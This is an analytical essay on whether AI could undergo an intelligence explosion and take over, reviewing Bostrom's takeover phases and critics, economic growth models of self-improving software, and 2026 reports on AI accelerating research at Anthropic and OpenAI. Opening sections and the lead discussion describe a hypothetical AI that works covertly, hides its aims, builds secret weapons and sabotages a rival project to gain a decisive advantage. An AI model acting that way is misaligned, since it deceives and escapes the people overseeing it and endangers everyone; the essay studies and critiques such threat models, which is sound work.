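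The fourth phase mostly describes outcomes. The AI strikes with a weapon it has secretly developed and deployed, or takes over existing weapons or political systems. Its construction projects then cover the Earth, perhaps within days or weeks. This speed depends on factories that build things molecule by molecule, which Bostrom assumes the AI has by then. The computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that Bostrom simply assumes a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power.

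Bostrom writes in the main text that the AI's power resides "in its brain, not its hands", and that one human helper would probably be enough for the covert phase. But he acknowledges in an endnote that the AI's technological advantage may depend on its access to laboratory equipment, to the extent that design and simulation can't replace experiments. He leaves open how far they can, which is the main thing one would need to know to assess the fourth step.

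### Benthall on data and hardware

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that recalcitrance is likely to rise. He points out that if it rises in step with intelligence, growth is linear, as in the bottom row of the table above. He wrongly says that Bostrom never mentions this possibility. Bostrom discusses easy improvements running out, and argues that a takeoff could still be fast if effort grew quickly enough to compensate.

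Benthall also has a more original argument, about prediction. An AI needs to predict well in order to do almost anything, including hacking and persuasion. He models prediction with Bayes's rule, which tells you how to revise your belief in a hypothesis *H* after seeing data *D*:

P(*H*|*D*) = P(*D*|*H*) P(*H*) / P(*D*)

Here P(*H*) is the probability you gave the hypothesis beforehand, and P(*H*|*D*) is the probability you should give it after seeing the data *D*. Benthall finds four ways to get better at this. You can calculate more accurately, but only until your calculations are perfect. You can calculate faster, up to the limit of your hardware. You could start with better prior beliefs, but you have no intelligent way of choosing them except by learning from data. Or you can get better data, but you have to collect it from the world. An AI that only rewrites its own code will therefore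 run out of improvements, and must then find more hardware and data to improve further.

Benthall identifies real limits but doesn't show that they are close. For most real problems, no computer can do the Bayesian calculation exactly, so there may be enormous room for better approximations. People face the same four limits, yet some people predict far better than others from the same information. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Don't Fear the Reaper* adds that the model leaves out key parts of reasoning, and that the subtitle presents the paper as a refutation of Bostrom even though Benthall admits in it that his argument is not decisive.

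Bostrom's AI can also buy computers and collect data, so it isn't limited to changing its own code. Benthall's point is then about how long this takes. An AI that needs the result of a six-month trial must wait six months or find a way to do without it. One guest in the podcasts that Truong and colleagues analyzed went further, arguing that intelligence emerges from a brain, a body and an environment working together, so an AI that keeps improving itself will meet exponentially growing friction. If he is right, even exponentially growing effort might not produce an explosion.

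### Three meanings of intelligence

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), the first post in an Effective Altruism Forum series, objects that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses and switches between them when his argument requires it. The series rates how plausible two of his conclusions are under each sense.

| What "intelligence" means | Quick takeoff | All six superpowers |
|---|---|---|
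| Ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that people can do | Highly unlikely | Highly likely |
| A single measurable quantity, rather like IQ | Likely | Highly unlikely |
| Skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end | Unclear | Highly unlikely |

No row of the table makes both conclusions likely. The objection is that Bostrom's equation needs a single number for intelligence, and there isn't one if intelligence is a collection of separate skills. Even if there is one, a machine could score highly and still be useless at designing AI.

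One reader replied that an AI could improve at several things at once, and the mathematics supports this. Suppose an AI has two skills, *A* and *B*, and each grows at a rate proportional to the other:

d*A*/d*t* = *rB* and d*B*/d*t* = *rA*

If *A* and *B* start out equal, both grow as e^(*rt*), just as a single quantity would. But if *B* can't improve, *A* grows only linearly. So an explosion requires all the skills that AI research depends on to improve together, but it doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. A critic who disputes the explosion should identify one of these skills that won't improve.

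MIRI makes a more general defence in reply to another critic. It concedes that arguments about AI risk use vague terms, but says that a term can be vague without changing its meaning partway through an argument, and that the debate stays much the same if we reword it to avoid "general intelligence". This works for the self-improvement loop, where we can talk about skill at AI research instead. It works less well for the superpowers, because it is no longer obvious that an AI with great skill at AI research will be good at manipulating people.

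### Days, months and the size of the lead

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* disputes the idea that a takeoff could last only days, arguing that Bostrom's reasons assume the speed they are supposed to prove. We can't infer how long people will need to build a machine from the fact that it can read a library in weeks. Bostrom also borrows Yudkowsky's point that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny on the scale of all possible minds, but even a small gap takes a long time to close if progress is slow. A reader objected that we must be able to learn something about the time from the size of the gap, but we can do so only if we also know the rate of progress.

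The essay also gives reasons to expect delays. Engineers need trial and error to make the parts of a complex AI work together, and many algorithms don't run much faster on more processors. New technology requires experiments on real materials, and most of these are too complicated to simulate. Building factories and power supplies and getting legal permits could take years or even decades.

These are good reasons to doubt a takeover within days, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require one. His own 18-month example is a moderate takeoff, which he argues can also produce a decisive lead. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and its nearest rival is six months behind. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom compares them to two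 cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the first one starts down the other side.

A six-month gap between the leading AI project and its nearest rival is realistic. Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, and found that the second country was between one month (in putting a person into space) and five years (in fitting several warheads to one missile) behind the first. The advantage a lead gives depends on how fast AI ability grows. If it doubles every 18 months, a project with a six-month lead is 26% more capable than its rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the project 64 times as capable.

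Kokotajlo tried to extend the argument to still slower takeoffs, arguing that one group could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even if AI were like the Industrial Revolution sped up 10 to 100 times. He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, and he offered an improved version.

A leader must also be able and willing to use its lead. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not take over the world. Bostrom thinks an AI would be less restrained, because it has no internal factions to fear and might take risks that a government wouldn't. It might also win with much less harm, and he imagines a lead so great that one side can disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anybody. He calls this "almost magical", and he doesn't say how it would work.

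In Bostrom's example, the rival becomes superintelligent in month 18, so the leader has six months to turn its intelligence into power. If it needs factories that take years to build, it will run out of time. But in those six months it only has to stop the rival project, not conquer the world, and sabotaging a data centre is a much smaller job than defeating an army. It would then have longer to build what it needs, though the sabotage would also have revealed its aims to a government that still has an army.

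## Growth models of self-improving software, 2025 to 2026

Economists have long measured how much research it takes to improve a technology, which is close to what Bostrom calls recalcitrance. Charles Jones published the standard model in 1995, which can explain why an economy grows at a steady rate while employing more and more researchers. Since 2025 several groups have applied it to AI. Most of them study a software-only explosion, in which AI keeps finding better algorithms for a fixed stock of chips, so progress wouldn't have to wait for new factories.

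### The growth equation

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let *L* be the labour that goes into improving it. Jones's model is then:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures crowding. Researchers working on the same problem at the same time duplicate effort and have to coordinate, so if λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.25, each time efficiency doubles, the percentage rate at which the same researchers improve it falls by 16%.

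While people do the research, *L* depends on hiring. Once AI can do all of it, more efficient software means more AI researchers on the same chips. If *C* is the number of chips, then *L* = *CA*, and the equation becomes:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, δ*C*^λ *A*^(λ−β). With *C* fixed, this rate rises with *A* only if λ is greater than β, which means the contribution of extra AI researchers must outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems. If λ equals β, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the rate falls but never reaches zero.

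The letter *r* causes confusion in this literature because Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, while Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses it for the ratio λ/β. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so either can be used to tell whether growth explodes, but they can differ widely as measures of how fast it speeds up. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3 give a ratio of 2 and an exponent of 1.3, while λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1 give the same ratio but an exponent of only 1.1.

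The exponent determines how long each doubling takes compared with the one before. The table shows its effect over ten doublings (an improvement of about 1,000 times).

| Exponent | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings, if the first takes 12 months | Ten doublings, if the first takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.81 times as long as the last | 56 months | 14 months |
| 1 | As long as the last | 120 months | 30 months |
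| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long as the last | 242 months | 61 months |

With an exponent of 1.3, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, 64 months if the first takes a year. Economists call this explosive growth, but the term describes the shape of the curve, and explosive growth can be slow at first. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months in an explosive process and 3 months in a fizzling one (exponent 0.8). After two years, the explosive process has improved the software less than 5-fold and the fizzling one about 50-fold. The explosive process doesn't catch up for another two and a half years. Estimating how much warning society would get therefore requires the starting speed as well as the exponent.

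### Forethought's estimates

Forethought, a research organization, estimates the ratio λ/β from history. In Jones's model, if research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, efficiency doubles λ/β times for every doubling of effort. One can therefore estimate the ratio by dividing the number of times efficiency doubled by the number of times effort doubled, over a period when people did the research. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in a field to represent effort.

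| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general (Forethought's rough estimate) | 4 |

Forethought gives most weight to image recognition, which is the closest of these fields to today's leading AI, but the plausible range there is 0.8 to 2.4, which allows for both an explosion and a fizzle in software progress. Forethought then raises the estimate to between 1 and 4, because these figures leave out gains in what AI can do and improvements that developers make after the main training run. Finally, it lowers the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more chips for their experiments every year, which wouldn't be the case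 in a software-only explosion.

Takeoff could still be fast with a ratio below 1. Forethought works out a case with a ratio of 0.7, in which the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer. AI software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought thinks this is roughly as fast as the leading AI systems were already improving, but the improvement would start from a much higher level.

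Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates AI progress after an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. The number of chips stays constant. The simulation runs many times with different values for the starting speed, the returns to research, the crowding of researchers and the distance to the best possible software. At least three years of AI progress at the recent pace fit into one year in about 60% of runs, and at least ten years in about 20%.

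The 900-fold increase in thinking has a much smaller effect on progress. In Forethought's equation, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times as fast, because of crowding and the fixed supply of chips. Having them think 30 times as fast avoids the crowding and speeds up progress by a factor of 5.5. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast. Forethought compared this result with surveys of AI researchers and other estimates, and cautiously chose 8 as its middle value.

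In the middle case, this initial jump matters more than the feedback. An eightfold speed-up that neither grew nor faded would produce eight years of software progress in a year. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so this equals four years of overall AI progress. The feedback adds very little, because each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, and the doublings start to lengthen about a sixth of the way to the best possible software. Forethought's main result therefore depends mostly on a company suddenly getting a huge number of fast researchers, and would largely hold without an intelligence explosion.

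The middle value for the returns to research, 1.2, comes from the estimate for image recognition and five adjustments.

| Adjustment | Estimate after it |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, before any adjustment | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | 4 |
| No extra chips for experiments | 3 |
| No larger systems to invent new algorithms for | 1.7 |
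| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

Every adjustment is a judgement, and the final estimate is close to the threshold of 1. Forethought doubles the estimate to allow for more capable AI, a compromise between the factor of 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. With a factor of 1.7 and the other adjustments unchanged, the final estimate falls to 1.0, and the middle case no longer produces an explosion.

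How far software could improve before reaching its limit is even harder to estimate. Forethought supposes that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. It then guesses how far one could improve on the brain. Better teaching material might help by a factor of 3 to 300, for example, and escaping the brain's physical constraints by a factor of 3 to 100. Multiplying guesses like these gives software between a million and 10 million billion times as efficient as the first automated researcher's. Forethought warns of "garbage in, garbage out" and says it puts little faith in the specific numbers, but the simulation can still show which guesses matter.

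### Whether chips would hold the researchers back

An AI company needs people or AIs to think of ideas and chips to test them. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well thinking can replace experiments. If σ is high, researchers who are short of chips can compensate by designing better experiments, but if it is zero, adding researchers doesn't help unless the company also adds chips.

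The table shows how total research effort changes if labour grows but the number of chips doesn't, assuming the two start out equally important.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

If σ is below 1, compute limits the pace of research no matter how much cognitive labor is added. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that growth can then explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find this implausible, since human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, which is that λ must exceed β. Forethought's simulation assumes that σ is exactly 1.

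Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies respond by buying much more computing power per researcher, the two are good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which is well within the range that allows an explosion.

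They then counted experiments instead of computing power. Tests on a tiny model may be a poor guide to the largest ones, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the latest model. With this measure, the same data gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

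The answers differ because the latest models grew faster than computing power got cheaper. A unit of computing power became cheaper relative to a researcher's wages, but a near-full-size experiment became more expensive. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. That looks like companies replacing people with computing power if computing was getting cheaper, but like companies paying more for experiments they couldn't do without if experiments were getting more expensive.

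The data do not show which of these readings is correct. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of full-size experiments a company can run therefore never changes in their data, which is a serious weakness in a study of how companies respond to that number. The ratio is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%.

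Forethought has two replies to the worry about chips. The first is that better algorithms let experiments of a fixed size run with less computing power. But if researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest model, that model benefits from the better algorithms too, and the same chips still allow only the same number of near-full-size runs. The second is that researchers can learn from much smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Switching to smaller experiments would multiply the number of useful ones, but only once. To get past the limit set by chips, AI researchers would have to keep learning the same things from smaller and smaller experiments, and nobody knows how long they could do that.

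Computing power can also grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two feedback loops: higher economic output pays for more research, and progress in one field of research helps the others. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors makes the growth curve turn vertical within six years. These loops make explosive growth easier to achieve, but a process that builds over years gives society more warning than one confined to a company's existing chips.

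### How long one trip round the loop takes

In the growth equation, AI improves continuously, and every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next. But a company has to design, train and test a new model before putting it to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it changes what kinds of growth are possible.

Ord proves that AI ability can become infinite by a given date only under two conditions. The generation times must shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time, and the gains must add up without limit. Enormous gains can't make up for slow generations. If every generation takes six months, for example, only ten fit into five years, and ten finite gains make a finite total, however large each one is. If the generations are quick enough, the gains can even get smaller, as long as their total still grows without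 limit.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI does the research behind the next doubling. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so they need only one year. The next doubling takes half a year, then a quarter, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years, computing speed has doubled infinitely many times. But if no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because new chips take time to make, speed stays finite. It reaches 64 times its starting level after four years, then keeps doubling every month, which makes it about 4,000 times faster each year.

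Ord's result also corrects one of Forethought's arguments. Training a leading model takes months, which could delay an explosion. Forethought suggests that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, the company could cut the time to a third and still train a model with ten times as much effective computing power. Forethought says that if each run is somewhat faster than the last, training times could eventually approach zero. But they could also keep shrinking and level off at, say, a week. Even if they did approach zero, the curve might not become vertical, because the total time could still grow without limit, as it does for training times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on.

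Ord thinks each round of improvement probably has a minimum length. Developing a new way of making chips can take decades, and designing a better main training run takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but it will soon run out of useful changes if the model itself stays the same. He therefore expects growth to speed up while AI takes over the research, then continue at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off. An AI industry that moved only ten times as fast would still make a decade of progress every year, which he considers dangerous.

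He also warns that no measurement over a few years can prove whether growth will become infinite, because that depends on the whole future of the process. An accelerating process may stall later, and one that looks too weak for infinite growth may speed up. This limits what anyone can conclude from the most recent attempts to measure the loop.

### Measuring the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, do not assume that AI can already do all the research. They multiply three quantities:

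strength of the loop = returns to research × how much better AI adds to research effort × how much better algorithms add to AI

The returns to research are again the ratio λ/β. If this ratio is above 1, progress speeds up even when the number of people and chips stays the same. The economists call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

They put the returns to research at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many tests. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to it. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort in turn, so each point must increase research effort by roughly 15%.

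There is little evidence on how much each point adds to productivity. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues take this at face value, assume that AI gave the engineers no help at the start, and get a gain of 9% per point. Productivity would then have doubled every 8 points. The loop needs a doubling every 4.5 points, so on these assumptions it has about 56% of the strength it needs.

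The economists think the fourfold figure is probably too high. Labour is also only one part of research, so making engineers four times as productive raises overall research productivity by less than that. A survey of technical workers elsewhere found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. With those figures, the same calculation gives the loop 14% to 28% of the strength it needs.

Ramez Naam, a science-fiction novelist and technology writer, comes close to this more pessimistic range in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". In the economists' calculation, this would correspond to AI having made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly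 underestimated it and that he might be doing the same.

But the answer could also be too low. The 9% is an average, and AI has probably added more per point recently than it did at first. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 of the 16 points and again over the last 4. The average would be the same, but the loop would already be strong enough, because 4 points are fewer than 4.5. The returns to research are also uncertain. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has algorithms becoming ten times as efficient every year instead of three. If nothing else changed, that would roughly double the returns and take the loop just past the threshold. But research inputs may also have grown faster than they assume, which would weaken the loop again.

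Two of the economists, writing for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution is fair because, with defensible inputs, the same formula gives a loop anywhere from a seventh of the necessary strength to slightly more than enough. Naam's estimate is a reasonable reading of the weaker evidence, but the data do not justify confidence in a shortfall of at least fivefold.

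A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably. As long as companies keep adding people and chips, a loop of strength *s* eventually multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 1/(1 − *s*). A strength of 56% gives a factor of 2.3, while Naam's 10% to 20% gives only 1.1 to 1.25. His disagreement with the optimists about AI's usefulness therefore makes a large difference to the expected speed of progress, even below the threshold.

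A strong feedback loop might weaken over time. Suppose half the cost of a training run comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Making the first process free would only halve the total cost, and then the improvement would stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary improvement a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where testing an idea takes few resources, such as in making existing programs run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

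Better algorithms may also be of little use without more chips. A study that the economists cite found that algorithms have improved faster for the largest models than for small ones. If the best ideas work only in ever larger training runs, a fixed stock of chips will hold back self-improvement. But companies have been planning for larger runs all along, so they may have looked for ideas that suit those runs. If they couldn't get more chips, they might find ideas that don't need larger runs. We can't tell from past data, because the companies have never had to try.

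### What the equations leave out

*A* in the growth equation is efficiency, so a thousandfold increase means doing the same work with a thousandth of the computing power, or running a thousand times as many copies. Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence. He regards it as a lower limit, since AI researchers could also work on making AI cleverer. But he notes that even unlimited computing power might not be enough to master tasks where no program can check the answer.

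Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating the abilities that AI research needs from those that the wider economy needs. The loop depends only on the research abilities, so it could speed up while AI improved little at anything else. In that case, the third of the five steps, in which the gains carry over to other abilities, would fail. Their equations show the conditions needed for the gains to carry over, but Cunningham and colleagues have no measurements of whether those conditions hold.

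None of these models covers the last two steps. In a very successful run of Forethought's simulation, a company might go from 30,000 AI researchers to 30 million, each faster and far more capable than before, but all still in data centres. The equations leave out laboratories, weapons and governments, and include money, if at all, only as a way to buy more chips and data. The economists warn in their discussion that a rapid acceleration could give one company or country much more power than its rivals, but they don't derive this from their model. Even if every number were right, we could use these models to estimate how much research an AI could do, but not what it could make anyone outside the data centre do.

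## What AI did for AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

The growth models depend on how much AI helps with AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues had little evidence of this beyond public test scores and staff surveys. Better evidence appeared in 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, published figures from their own research departments, and METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's. The two companies provide the first real test of whether AI can do AI research and whether the feedback loop then speeds up.

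### Which parts of the work AI does

Anthropic divides the work into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training runs, and research, which means deciding what experiments to run and interpreting the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025.

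Claude is also good at running experiments once somebody has set the goal. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, its staff ask it to speed up code that trains a small AI. In May 2025 the best Claude model made the code run about 3 times as fast. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

In a more open-ended test, Anthropic asked Claude agents to find out how a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not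 transfer cleanly to full-size models, which bears on the compute bottleneck because it is a case of small experiments being a poor guide to large models.

Anthropic says that people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach, but it has some evidence that the gap is closing. Its staff collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, gave various models the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the human's was better. It preferred the best model's proposal 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These results are good evidence of improvement, but they are not much use for judging whether Claude has better judgement than people, because Anthropic picked only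 moments when the person was going wrong.

OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announces that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* cites some of the report's figures. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a human worked. But high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output, and more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to step in at least once.

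The agents' performance is also uneven. In November, OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled "The jagged frontier". Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

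AI carries out much of the research, but people still make most of the decisions about what to pursue. Some critics expect these decisions to slow down everything else. Anthropic replies that great ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Research could also speed up a lot before human decisions become the limit. If choosing directions takes 5% of a researcher's time and AI makes the other 95% instant, the researcher gets through 20 times as much work. However, experiments are not instant, because they need chips as well as somebody to run them.

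### From lines of code to research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate the effect on research. He found that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

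It is doubtful that the code is worth as much as before, because some of it does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic hadn't assigned anyone to make them, which suggests it didn't think they were worth four years of an engineer's time.

Anthropic's staff estimated a larger gain than Kwa's minimum. In March 2026, 130 employees in its research teams answered a poll, and the median reply was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, explains that Anthropic would then be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but getting four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, from every technical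 employee in each hour. Redwood thought that very unlikely.

Such polls are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, and criticized the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own studies had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses a more informative question, how quickly the models themselves improve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment,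 though it used Anthropic's models for free.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues used.

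| How METR analyzed the index | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range over other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

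METR also tried to find the cause of the acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other things probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

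Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers go faster. A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, and White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK office, replied on 4 December. He said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not release the full report, and he accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. The full report would probably not settle the matter, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

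The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that progress had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

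### What a doubled pace requires

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much more. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

If half of earlier progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Researchers also need chips for experiments. If thinking and experiments are equally important, and the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, thinking has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner,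 which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from their latest internal models.

Such self-reports are poor, so the agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra's calculation also assumes that thinking can replace experiments fairly well (an elasticity of substitution of 1, in the terms of the growth models). If the elasticity were 0.5 and the chips for experiments stayed on their old path, extra thinking could at most double research effort, so AI researchers could not have made algorithms improve three times as fast. METR's finding is therefore some evidence against a tight compute bottleneck, but not strong evidence. At the low end of METR's range, overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, which requires algorithms to improve only 1.6 times as fast, and that is possible even with an elasticity of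 0.5.

Cotra adds that the speed-up must keep growing just to maintain the new pace, because ideas keep getting harder to find while the human workforce grows no faster than before. If AI's help grows fast enough to keep raising the pace, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The assessment covers too short a period to tell which is happening.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measurement that does not depend on test questions. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

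OpenAI reported the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Part of this contrast may come from how OpenAI measured it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits the sample of text is small and that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the ratio. The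 change could not produce a fall in 2026, because it happened two years earlier.

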